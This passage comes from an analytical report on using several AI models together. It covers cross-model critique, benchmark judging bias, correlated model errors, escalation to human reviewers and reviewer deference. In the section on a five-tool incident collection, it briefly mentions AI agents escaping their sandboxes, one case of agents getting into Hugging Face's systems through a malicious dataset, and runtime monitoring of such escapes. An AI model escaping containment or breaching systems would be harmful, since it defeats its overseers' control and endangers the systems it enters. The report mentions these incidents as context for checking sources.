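| Second step | Claude reviews and revises the draft | A judge model compares the reports | A synthesiser combines the answers |
| Main result | One revised report | Both reports and a summary | One answer that notes differences |

Only Council and Model Council collect separate answers to the same question. In Critique, Claude reads GPT's draft before responding, so the draft can influence its judgment. Any disagreement is also absorbed into the revised text, where a reader cannot tell which changes correct errors and which only improve the wording.

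Castellano advises users to "move forward with confidence" where the models agree and to dig deeper where they disagree. The first half of that advice is risky. In the leaderboard data from Kim and colleagues, when two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time.

Both Microsoft modes are still part of Frontier, an early-access programme for Copilot customers. In April 2026, Microsoft's support page described Critique as running by default, but by September users had to select it. The roadmap from Microsoft (2026) first listed Critique's general release for July. Microsoft later moved the date to December, and in late November it still listed the feature as in development. In June 2026, Model Council was available only on the web and only to subscribers on Perplexity's Max plans, which start at $200 a month.

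A tool can use several models without comparing their answers. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that Copilot Cowork, a tool that carries out longer tasks, can split a complex request into parts, assign each to a different model, and merge the results. If no two models answer the same question, their answers can't be checked for disagreement.

### The 13.88% lead on DRACO

Microsoft's main evidence for Critique is a score on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields, including medicine, law and finance. gauravanand reports that Researcher with Critique beat the best earlier system on this test by 13.88%.

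Perplexity led the work on the test described in *DRACO* (2026). The researchers started with requests from Perplexity users who had been unhappy with the answers. A language model removed personal details and made the requests broader and more specific. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors and lawyers, then used AI help to write an average of 39 marking criteria per task. An AI judge decides whether a report meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, minus penalties, as a percentage of the maximum.

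Perplexity's own system came first in the original results, which might suggest a biased test, although two steps in the test's design would tend to lower that system's score. The researchers started from requests the system had handled badly, and they sent criteria back for revision whenever it scored above 90%.

Microsoft used GPT-5.2 as the judge, the strictest of the three that the DRACO researchers had tried. With that judge, the best earlier system, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 50.4 out of 100. Researcher with Critique scored about 57.4, a gain of 7.0 points. The 13.88% is that gain as a share of 50.4. With the reported standard error of 1.90 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 3.3 to 10.7 points.

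The choice of judge makes a large difference to the scores, as this selection from the DRACO results shows.

| System | Judged by GPT-5.2 | Judged by Gemini 3 Pro | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, running on Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 42.7 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
| Google's Gemini Deep Research | 37.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI's system, running on o3 | 31.7 | 52.1 | 49.4 |
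| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 31.9 | 46.7 | 58.7 |

When Gemini 3 Pro graded the same reports five times, each system's score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. Changing the judge moved the top system's score by as much as 25 points. The fact that one judge scores consistently therefore does not show that another judge would give a similar score.

The judges agreed on the top four places but not on the full ranking of seven systems, which *DRACO* describes as stable across judges. Gemini 3 Pro put OpenAI's system 5.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 put it 9.3 points behind. Sonnet may favour text from its own developer's models. GPT-5.2 scored those two systems almost equally, so it shows no clear sign of favouring OpenAI's work, but Microsoft had an OpenAI model grade reports that another OpenAI model had drafted.

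The lead over Perplexity comes from a comparison of two whole products with different models, search tools and instructions, so it does not isolate the reviewing model's contribution. A second comparison, between Researcher with Critique and Researcher with a single model, comes closer. Critique added 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy, and it also improved citations. The gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten fields.

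If these gains are on the same 100-point scale as the overall score, Critique can account for only about three points of Researcher's seven-point lead over Perplexity, because the overall score is roughly a weighted average of the four categories. Researcher would then have been about four points ahead before any second model reviewed its work.

Even the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a different model, because Critique also adds another round of work. GPT might have improved its own draft if Microsoft had given it the same checklist and amount of computation, but the blog post doesn't report a test of this.

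### What the score can and cannot show

The result is reasonable evidence that Critique's reports meet more of the specialists' criteria. Other work suggests that automated graders can also pick the reports people prefer. *CompareDR* (2026) tested a different grader on reports from nine research systems, and the grader's choices matched 69 of 80 human preferences (86%). However, people can prefer a report without noticing its factual errors.

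A report can score higher on factual accuracy in DRACO while making more false statements. Of the 20.5 factual criteria in the average task, 20.1 reward a report for stating an expected fact correctly and 0.4 penalise a specific error. A report that adds three expected facts and three false ones would usually gain points in this category. Penalties in other categories for unsupported claims could offset some of that gain.

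DRACO also grades only the finished report, so it does not measure whether the reviewer's objections reliably pointed to errors. Suppose a draft contains ten mistakes. One reviewer objects to those ten passages and nothing else. Another objects to the same ten and to 90 correct passages, which are then harmlessly reworded. The two final reports could get the same score, even though every objection from the first reviewer identified a mistake and only one in ten from the second did. To measure that reliability, Microsoft would have to record each objection and check whether the draft was wrong at that point.

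The published DRACO results do not include Council. An independent analyst, Berry (2026), concludes that Researcher's multi-model modes may make first drafts more reliable, but that an expert still has to review the output and check its sources.

### Two models extracting data for medical reviews

Medical researchers compared independent readers long before language models existed. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question according to a fixed plan. Two people, working separately, usually decide which studies to include (screening) and then copy the relevant details from each one (data extraction). They discuss any conflicts, and a third person settles those that remain. Research teams have begun to test language models as one or both of the readers.

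A 2025 study used GPT-4-turbo and Claude-3-Opus for living systematic reviews, which researchers update as new studies appear. The review article *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that when the two models extracted the same answer, it was right 94% of the time, compared with about 80% for single models. The difference overstates the benefit of using two models, because the 94% excludes every answer on which they disagreed, which were probably harder.

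Pairing the models also cut the rate of invented information from about 2.5% to 0.25%. Comparing their outputs should catch this kind of error best, because two models will seldom produce the same invented number.

A language model can also replace one human reader. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement between the model and human reviewers, and a 5.2% error rate for the model. If both figures cover the same items, the model and the humans disagreed on 7.6% of them, and model errors can account for at most 5.2 percentage points of that. The model's answer therefore did not count as an error in at least three out of ten disagreements.

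In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and published enough detail to show what comparing the models' answers would miss. Each model separately extracted 48 details, such as patients' ages, graft types and failure rates, from each of eight papers on repeat knee surgery in young patients. Two medical students compiled reference answers, and a surgical resident checked them and then compared each model's answers with them.

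| Result | Fields |
|---|---|
| Both models fully right | 315 |
| Only GPT-5.2 fully right | 13 |
| Only Gemini 3 Pro fully right | 11 |
| Neither fully right, same grade | 43 |
| Neither fully right, different grades | 2 |
| Total | 384 |

At least one model was fully right on 339 fields (88%). The study's abstract gives 365 (95%), but its main table and its counts by topic both add up to 339. An answer that gave the right average but left out the range counted as only partly right, and Vivekanantha and colleagues attribute most of the errors to omissions like this.

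The two models tended to fail on the same fields. GPT-5.2 was less than fully right on 56 fields and Gemini 3 Pro on 58. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed on about eight of the same fields, but they did so on 45. This implies an error correlation of about 0.75, higher than that of any pair in Kohli's panel of nine judges. Some papers were harder than others, and in one, both models gave only partly right answers on 11 of the 48 fields. Both models also received the same instructions, so any unclear wording could have misled both.

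The study does not report how often two flawed answers matched. In the worst case, the models would appear to agree on every field where their answers received the same grade. A person who checked only the 26 fields with different grades would then catch 13 of GPT-5.2's 56 flawed answers, leaving 43 among the other 358 fields (12%). The real result could be better, because a reviewer could see the disagreement when two models give different wrong numbers. But comparing the answers would not reveal the error if both models left out the same range.

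Disagreement was more useful for finding fields that a person could easily fix. In 24 of the 26 fields where the models' answers received different grades, one answer was fully right. Neither model was clearly more reliable in these cases, since GPT-5.2 was right in 13 and Gemini 3 Pro in 11.

These figures come from only eight papers, all from an earlier review by the same research group. The resident who graded the answers could also see which model had written each one. Running both models cost only $3.22 in total, and they took 27 and 36 minutes. Vivekanantha and colleagues recommend the method as a first pass before human checking, and the 43 shared failures are a good reason to check the undisputed fields too.

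Shared errors are a particular risk in screening, because a relevant study that both models reject may never reach a human reader. Reviewers can reduce the risk by keeping any study that either model accepts. If each model wrongly rejects 10% of the relevant studies, the review would lose 1% of them if the errors were independent, but nearly 8% if the errors had a correlation of 0.75, as in the extraction test. The correlation in screening could be quite different, so a review team would need to measure it on studies that people have already screened.

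### An incident collection built with five tools

Medical reviewers extract the same details from a fixed set of papers, but tools that search the open web for events can also differ in which events they find. *Five AI Tools, One Atlas* (Miner, 2026) describes a project in which five tools (Antigravity, Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and a bot based on Grok) are each compiling a collection of 2026's school data breaches and cases of AI systems escaping their controls. No tool has access to the others' findings until all five collections are finished.

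A separate step will then sort the incidents into those that several tools found, those that only one found, and those the tools disagree about. Miner plans to keep incidents that only one tool found, because that tool may have read an official filing the others missed. Agreement will count only as a lead, since the tools draw on overlapping parts of the web.

By 2 December, only Antigravity's collection had been checked. A separate AI session compared its claims with the original sources for the incidents Miner planned to write about. Most of the claims held up, but four details did not:

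- The collection gave numbers of "escaped" and tested agents in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Neither company had published them.
- It described more than 17,000 recorded events as actions, although Hugging Face had counted the actions separately.
- It credited runtime monitoring with a reduction in escapes of up to 96%. That figure came from a test in which the researchers told the model the rules of its sandbox, the restricted environment it was meant to stay in.
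- It dated another incident to January 2026, although the paper describing it had appeared on 31 December 2025.

Miner found all four mistakes by checking sources, so the case doesn't show whether comparing the five tools would have exposed them. It also gives no error rate, because Miner doesn't report how many claims the AI session checked. The five tools may not use five independent models, since Cursor can run models from several developers.

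The project does illustrate how tools can differ when neither is wrong. Schools sometimes tell families about a breach months after the intruders got in, and two tools could each report a different one of these dates as the date of the breach. Even the original sources can conflict. Hugging Face said the agents got into its systems through a malicious dataset, while OpenAI's later account mentioned exposed credentials and other vulnerabilities. Miner's collection will show differing versions side by side with their sources, without averaging them or choosing one.

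### What a summary of disagreements can lose

Council's cover letter and Model Council's combined answer both depend on another model to select which differences matter. That model can drop a difference that looks minor but changes the conclusion. Suppose one report finds that vitamin D alone does not prevent fractures, and another finds a small benefit when people also take calcium. Summarizing both as finding "little or no effect" would be defensible, but the reader would not learn that the reports considered different treatments.

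A summary can also replace conflicting answers with one that nobody gave. The three judges of Perplexity's top DRACO system gave it 70.5, 50.4 and 75.5. The average, 65.5, matches none of these scores and hides the 25-point gap between the highest and lowest. Averaging the two dates of a school breach would be worse, because the resulting date would not match any actual event.

A synthesiser that resolves conflicts between models has to judge which answer is right, and it may make the same mistake as the models it is judging. If two models repeat a common error and the third answers correctly, the synthesiser can easily choose the majority's answer. The user then reads a single confident statement, with no sign of the two-to-one split. A note that the models differed helps only if it includes each model's answer.

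Neither gauravanand nor Castellano reports how many disagreements the summaries leave out. The closest evidence is indirect. Al Azher and colleagues found fewer of the known limitations after adding an analyser and a merging coordinator, and some of the failed debates in *M3MAD-Bench* lost a right answer along the way.

Measuring the loss directly would be fairly simple. A reviewer would list every conflict between two full reports, count how many appear in the summary, and check the sources to see which report was right in each case. The last step matters most. Suppose two reports conflict on 20 points, and the user's main report is wrong on four of them. A summary that lists 15 of the conflicts keeps 75% of them, but if it omits three of the four that involve errors in the main report, it keeps only a quarter of the useful warnings. Council's users can run this check themselves because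 they receive both reports in full.

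## Sending disputed cases to human reviewers

Workflows that find conflicts between AI systems usually handle them by escalation, a rule that sends some items to a human or a stronger system and accepts the rest. The rule must specify what counts as a dispute, whether the systems get another round or a source check first, how much disagreement triggers a review, who does the review, what the reviewer sees, and what happens to items on which the systems agree.

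### Before an item reaches a reviewer

The number of cases sent to human reviewers depends on how a dispute is defined. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models (GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen) scored about 1,000 short written answers, with 3.0 as the minimum passing score. The models disagreed on whether 155 of the answers passed. A rule that escalated the 5% of answers with the largest score differences would send 50 to reviewers. If only the pass matters, disagreement about passing is the better trigger, because scores of 2.9 and 3.1 are close but give different results, while scores of 4 and 5 both pass.

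Letting the systems discuss cases before human review shortens the queue, but partly by hiding errors. In Shu's test on computer programs, a queue based on the votes after discussion would have contained none of the panel's 22 remaining errors. When the dispute is about a fact, checking the source is safer. If two systems report different numbers of patients in a trial, checking the trial's paper will usually settle the dispute, and a reviewer is needed only when it doesn't.

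Some systems limit the number of rounds. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper on machine learning theory. Three agents with competing goals debate the plan and must state their disagreements openly and settle them. When more rounds seem likely to add little, the system's instructions encourage it to stop, show its current state and ask the researcher for direction. Earlier versions often kept going long after the work was good enough, which wasted money and sometimes made the result worse. The goal is at most ten human interventions per paper, so the system cannot ask about every dispute.

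### Choosing a threshold

Measured against the most common human label, the majority verdict of Kohli's panel of nine AI judges was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items. Of these errors, 251 were on the 681 disputed items and 29 were on the 319 unanimous ones. Sending every disputed item to a human reviewer would cover 90% of the errors, or about 60 more than the 191 expected from reviewing the same number of items at random. Any rule that escalates only disputed items would miss the 29 errors on unanimous ones.

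Reviewers could also look only at the closer votes. The table is calculated from Kohli's accuracy figures for each kind of split. The last three columns show how many errors remain in all 1,000 final answers if the reviewer's answer replaces the panel's.

| Items reviewed | Number reviewed | Panel errors reached | Errors reached by random review | Errors left, perfect reviewers | Errors left, 90% accurate reviewers | Errors left, 80% accurate reviewers |
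|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| Leading answer has 5 votes or fewer | 168 | 89 | 47 | 191 | 208 | 225 |
| 6 votes or fewer | 344 | 157 | 96 | 123 | 157 | 192 |
| 7 votes or fewer | 503 | 213 | 141 | 67 | 117 | 168 |
| 8 votes or fewer (all disputes) | 681 | 251 | 191 | 29 | 97 | 165 |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 280 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Going down the table, reviewers must check more items to find each error. They check 1.9 items per error when the leading answer has five votes or fewer, 4.7 when the vote is eight to one, and 11 when it is unanimous. At $3 per review, finding an error costs about $6, $14 and $33 respectively. Reviewing the eight-to-one votes therefore loses money if each uncaught error costs $10, but reviewing every item is worthwhile if each costs $50, provided the reviewers are always right.

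This calculation changes if reviewers make mistakes, because they then replace some right answers with wrong ones. Reviewing a group of items reduces the number of errors only if the panel's error rate in that group is higher than the reviewer's. The panel is wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items, so a reviewer who errs 10% of the time would slightly increase the number of errors in that group. If reviewers err 20% of the time, having them check all 178 items that had a single dissenter would remove only about two errors.

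Adding a second reviewer for disputed items can be a better use of time than reviewing unanimous items as well. Suppose two people review each disputed item separately and a third decides when they differ. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent on two-option questions, their combined accuracy is 97.2%. Using this process on the 681 disputed items would reduce total errors from 97 to about 48 and require about 800 extra reviews. Having one person review each of the 319 unanimous items instead would leave 100 errors.

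These figures assume that reviewers are equally accurate on all items, but disputed items are often harder for people too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had two people re-examine cases in which AI verdicts on summaries conflicted with the original human labels. The two agreed on 87.8% of 41 cases from one dataset and 83% of 100 cases from another. Because there were only two possible verdicts, one person had to be wrong whenever they differed, so their average error rate was at least half their disagreement rate, or 6.1% and 8.5% for the two datasets. The models matched the human labels much more closely when these new verdicts replaced the original ones, which suggests that some of the apparent AI errors were mistakes in the original labels.

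On Kohli's items, a careful reviewer can also count as wrong just for choosing a defensible minority reading.

### Trust or Escalate

Kohli could compare thresholds only because every item already had a human label. In practice, a user has to choose a threshold using a small labelled sample and then apply it to new items. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025) gives a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. An AI judge chooses the better of two texts, and its choice is meant to match the one most people would make. If its confidence is below the threshold, a stronger judge takes over. If the strongest judge is not confident enough either, the system gives no verdict, and a user could send the item to a person.

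The judge estimates its confidence by simulating human annotators. For each of five annotators, it receives five of that person's past choices and predicts the probability that they would prefer text A to text B in a new pair. It then averages the five probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.74.

When GPT-4-turbo judged chatbot replies on the AlpacaEval test, prompting it several times with examples of different annotators' choices raised the AUROC to 0.72, from 0.64 using the model's own probability. The average gap between its confidence and its actual agreement with people fell from 0.22 to 0.10. But the AUROC was still 0.71 when Jung and colleagues assigned the annotators' choices at random, so most of the improvement in ranking came from prompting the model several times with different examples rather than from imitating real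 people.

The next step is calibration, for which Jung and colleagues typically used 500 items with human labels. The procedure starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it in small steps. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with the human label among the items above the threshold, then calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. It stops before this limit exceeds the rate the user will accept.

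Suppose the user will accept 10% disagreement between the judge and people, and wants 90% confidence that the true rate is no higher. At one threshold, 200 calibration items qualify and the judge differs from people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper confidence limit is about 8.8%, so the procedure tries a looser threshold. There, 250 items qualify and the judge differs on 20, or 8%. The upper limit is now about 10.7%, so the procedure keeps the previous threshold, even though the observed rate is still below 10%.

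The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the judge agrees with people on at least a share 1 − α of the items it decides, where α is the accepted rate of disagreement and δ is the accepted risk of a bad calibration. It relies on testing the thresholds in a fixed order. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it tests, and the upper limit is set so that this happens with probability at most δ. With three judges, each gets a third of δ and is calibrated on the items that the earlier judges left undecided. The overall rate of disagreement is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

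On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo decided 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4-turbo with a threshold chosen only from the observed agreement rate decided a similar share of items (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On chatbot replies, with a target of 85%, the cascade decided 63.2% of items and met the target in 91.0% of splits.

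The guarantee requires the calibration items to come from the same source as the new ones. Jung and colleagues calibrated on replies from one set of chatbots and tested on replies from others. The cascade still met its targets in at least 90.7% of divisions, although coverage was 31.8% at a target of 90%. This was a mild change, since both sets of replies came from the same collection of conversations. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all the items the judges decide, so the error rate on a rare type of item can be high. It covers agreement with human labels, which can be wrong.

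The same calibration works with any confidence score, including a panel's vote split. Across all of Kohli's items, the panel was wrong on 29 of the 319 where it was unanimous. With the same settings, the upper limit on the error rate for those items would be about 11.5%. Even the strictest threshold, which accepts only unanimous items, would therefore miss a target of 90% agreement, and every item would have to go to a person. A target of 88% would let the unanimous items through.

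### Escalating when models disagree

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested a simpler rule with no calibration. Two small models sort a patient's message into self-care, a routine visit, urgent review by a clinician, or emergency care. If they choose the same category, the system accepts it; otherwise, a person decides. Across five pairings of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the rule escalated 32% to 43% of 300 messages. The agreed category was right only 54% to 60% of the time. With the most accurate pair, the rule would accept 192 messages, about 77 of them in the wrong category.

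Agreement on self-care was highly reliable, but agreement on urgent review was right only about a quarter of the time. Zhou and Li suggest that a future system might accept agreed self-care messages, with audits, and send all urgent and emergency messages to a person. Mistakes also differ in severity, since a needless urgent review wastes a clinician's time while a missed emergency can kill someone. The test included only 26 emergencies, so the rate of missed ones is very uncertain.

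Zhou and Li also report a large rise in the combined score when people decide the disputed messages, but this assumes that those people are always right. Their answer key also has weaknesses, since two researchers who were not acting as clinicians made it by correcting labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38% of which they changed.

The table compares the triage results with two larger panels.

| Source | When a person decides | Items escalated | Errors among agreed items |
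|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Li | Two models choose different levels of care | 32–43% | 40–46% |
| *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* | Three models split on whether an answer passes | About 16% | About 11% |
| Kohli | Nine judges are not unanimous | 68% | 9% |

The short-answer results show that a rule that rarely escalates cases can miss most errors. All three models were wrong on 89 answers. Their individual error counts imply that two of the three were wrong on another 60, which were among the 155 disputed answers. Reviewing every dispute would therefore reach 60 of the majority's 149 errors, or 40%, compared with 90% for Kohli's panel. However, reviewing 155 answers at random would reach only about 23 errors, so reviewing the disputed answers would reach 2.6 times as many as random review, compared with 1.3 times for Kohli's panel.

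When every model gives the same wrong answer, no rule based on disagreement can detect the error. Liu calls the share of such questions the shared-error floor, and predicts it by multiplying the chance that all the models are wrong by the chance that, when they are, they all pick the same tempting answer. Suppose four models are each 70% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. In Liu's statistical model, all four are wrong on 9.3% of questions. If each model picks the tempting answer 60% of the time when it is wrong, all four pick it in 13% of those cases (0.6⁴), which gives a floor of 1.2%.

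For a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, the measured floor was 0.4% on competition mathematics (MATH-500), 3.0% on graduate science questions (GPQA) and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. The reason for the high floor on MMLU-Pro is unclear. Liu attributes it to the benchmark's ten-option format, but more options should make wrong answers less likely to match by chance. Low accuracy doesn't seem to explain it either, since the panel was less accurate on GPQA (37%) than on MMLU-Pro (46%).

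Disputed cases can also go to a stronger model first. Gorbett and Jana tested using a second model's perplexity to choose which questions to send. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between a weaker and a stronger model this recovered, averaged over every possible number of questions sent. On MMLU, choosing by perplexity recovered 80% of the gap, and choosing by the weaker model's own entropy recovered 55%. The entropy result is barely better than choosing at random, which would recover 50% by the same formula because sending a random 30% of questions, for example, closes 30% of the gap on average.

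### Checking a sample of agreed items

If reviewers see only disputed cases, they can't measure how often the systems agree on a wrong answer. They also need to check some agreed cases, chosen at random so that the results apply to the rest. If 5% of agreed answers are wrong, the chance that n checks find no errors is 0.95ⁿ. Reviewers would therefore need 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and 90 for a 99% chance.

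Finding an error takes fewer checks than measuring the error rate. A user needs around 460 checks to estimate a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points. Checking 59 of Kohli's 319 unanimous items would find only about five of the 29 errors on average, but it would show the user that unanimous answers are less reliable than they look. The user could then review more of them or change the panel.

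A single random sample can miss problems in a small group of items. Among the patient messages, the error rate for cases the systems agreed were self-care was very different from the rate for those they agreed were urgent, and an overall figure would hide this. A clinic that wanted to detect a 5% error rate in each of the four categories would need 59 checks in each, or 236 in total. It could start with the category where a mistake would do the most harm.

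Checkers should not see the AI answer before giving their own. A person who sees three systems agree may defer to them and miss the errors the check is meant to find. If checkers who would otherwise be right held their ground against a unanimous wrong answer only 21% of the time, a 5% error rate would look like 1%. They would then need 284 checks instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The 21% comes from an experiment on how people respond to several AI advisers.

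### How people respond to conflicting AI answers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 crowd workers make 50 yes/no predictions each with help from one, three or five AI advisers. The workers predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that were each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. The workers gave their own answer first, then read each adviser's answer and explanation, and could change their answer.

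Three advisers gave better results than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Using five advisers did not improve results further. The table shows the three-adviser results for cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Adopted a right majority answer: unanimous | Adopted a right majority answer: two to one | Kept own right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Kept own right answer against a wrong majority: two to one |
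|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Participants tended to follow a unanimous panel whether it was right or wrong. On the income task, participants with the right answer gave it up 79% of the time when all three advisers were wrong. A single dissenter cut this to 40%, but participants also rejected a correct majority 54% of the time when one adviser dissented, compared with 10% when all three agreed.

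With five AI advisers, participants became more accurate after seeing advice that split four to one, but not when it split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba think the near-even splits confused people. These splits may also contain little information, because if the advisers were independent, a three-to-two majority would be no more reliable than one adviser. Some participants described feeling pushed, and one wrote that the majority "seemed more correct" after the AI had repeatedly contradicted them.

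*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which crowd workers decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first two, with 428 and 516 participants, everyone saw an AI recommendation and some always saw a second opinion too. The second opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. In the first experiment, people who saw it also took longer and were more confident in their correct decisions. The results were similar whether the second opinion was presented as coming from a person or another AI.

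Lu and colleagues think the second opinion often did harm by contradicting a correct AI recommendation. In the third experiment, with 336 participants, some people could ask for a second opinion. Having this option did not slow their decisions. Those who used it relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't, so this result is less reliable than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

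These experiments are a reason not to give reviewers every AI answer on every item. But the participants were crowd workers doing simple prediction tasks, and they could not look anything up. A specialist who can check the sources may be harder to sway.

### What reviewers should see, and in what order

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI answers can still be influenced by them. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, all participants committed to an answer first, yet they often changed their minds when the panel was unanimous. The main benefit of asking first is a record of the reviewer's independent judgment. If that judgment matches one side of a dispute, it counts as an extra vote that the AI systems did not influence. A switch after seeing the AI answers is weaker evidence unless the reviewer can point to a fact or an argument that caused it.

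In *When Models Disagree* (2026), four models and a human annotator each labelled the same 40 public comments and supplied a short quotation as evidence. The annotator saw none of the models' output. The quotations let a reviewer compare the evidence for two labels without knowing how many models chose each one.

Neither Tsuchiya and Baba nor Lu and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better when they judge a case before seeing the AI answers, and neither study varied the order of the advisers' answers. Shuffling the answers takes almost no effort and keeps the same model's answer from always appearing first or last. Hiding the vote count until the reviewer has read the arguments is also sensible, given how strongly unanimity affected people. But the count is evidence, so a good compromise is to reveal it before the final decision, together with the majority's past error rate for votes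 split the same way.

Sending more cases to a reviewer can leave more errors in the final answers, because the reviewer has less time for each case. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours for Kohli's items. Reviewing all 681 disputes allows about three and a half minutes for each, while reviewing only the 344 closest votes allows seven. If the extra time raises the reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 95%, the final answers contain about 165 errors with the longer queue and 140 with the shorter one, including 94 in disputed items the reviewer never sees.

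Delays also rise sharply as a reviewer nears full capacity. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times, suppose a reviewer can handle 100 items a day. The average time to finish an item, including the wait, is 0.05 days when 80 arrive daily, 0.2 days when 95 arrive, and a whole day when 99 arrive. Above 100, the backlog keeps growing. Adding more AI systems can push the number of disputed items past the reviewer's capacity, because larger panels disagree more often.

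When there are too many disputed cases to review, a workflow can require more disagreement before it sends a low-stakes item to reviewers, and keep their time for items where an error would do the most harm. It should also mark the remaining disputes as unreviewed. If it accepts the majority answer without that label, readers will assume that someone has checked it.

### When to report the dispute

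Some disputed cases have no single correct answer for a reviewer to find. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI and human labels from 14 studies and found that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that two human coders had also labelled differently. It attributes much of this to ambiguity in the text or in the labelling instructions. In such cases, a reviewer's label would add another opinion without settling the dispute. Rewriting the instructions could resolve many of these cases, and if the text itself supports two readings, reporting both is the honest result.

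Disagreement among Kohli's judges tracked human disagreement only weakly, so a split panel is not enough to show that a text is ambiguous. Two human reviewers working separately can provide better evidence. If they choose different answers and each can defend theirs from the same text, a third reviewer may break the tie without removing the ambiguity.

Sasahara and colleagues also warn against presenting a contested issue as settled. The question of whether two drugs interact has a right answer, while the question of whether a policy is fair usually depends on people's values. The researchers argue that an AI system should not decide alone which kind of question it is facing. In a policy dispute, a reviewer can correct factual errors and set out the competing priorities, but the person or group with authority over the decision should choose between them.

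Even a factual dispute can be worth reporting if the minority answer is a warning. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of a medical scan in which one system finds nothing concerning and another raises the possibility of cancer. They recommend keeping warnings of serious risk visible even when the system combines the answers into one. A warning that is right in only one of twenty cases can still justify another scan.

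A useful report of a dispute gives each answer, the evidence for it and what would settle the dispute. For the vitamin D question, it might note that two systems relied on trials of vitamin D alone and the third on trials that added calcium. If trials of the same treatment conflict, the report should state this and give each trial's size and result, because a reviewer's yes or no alone would hide the uncertainty from the reader.
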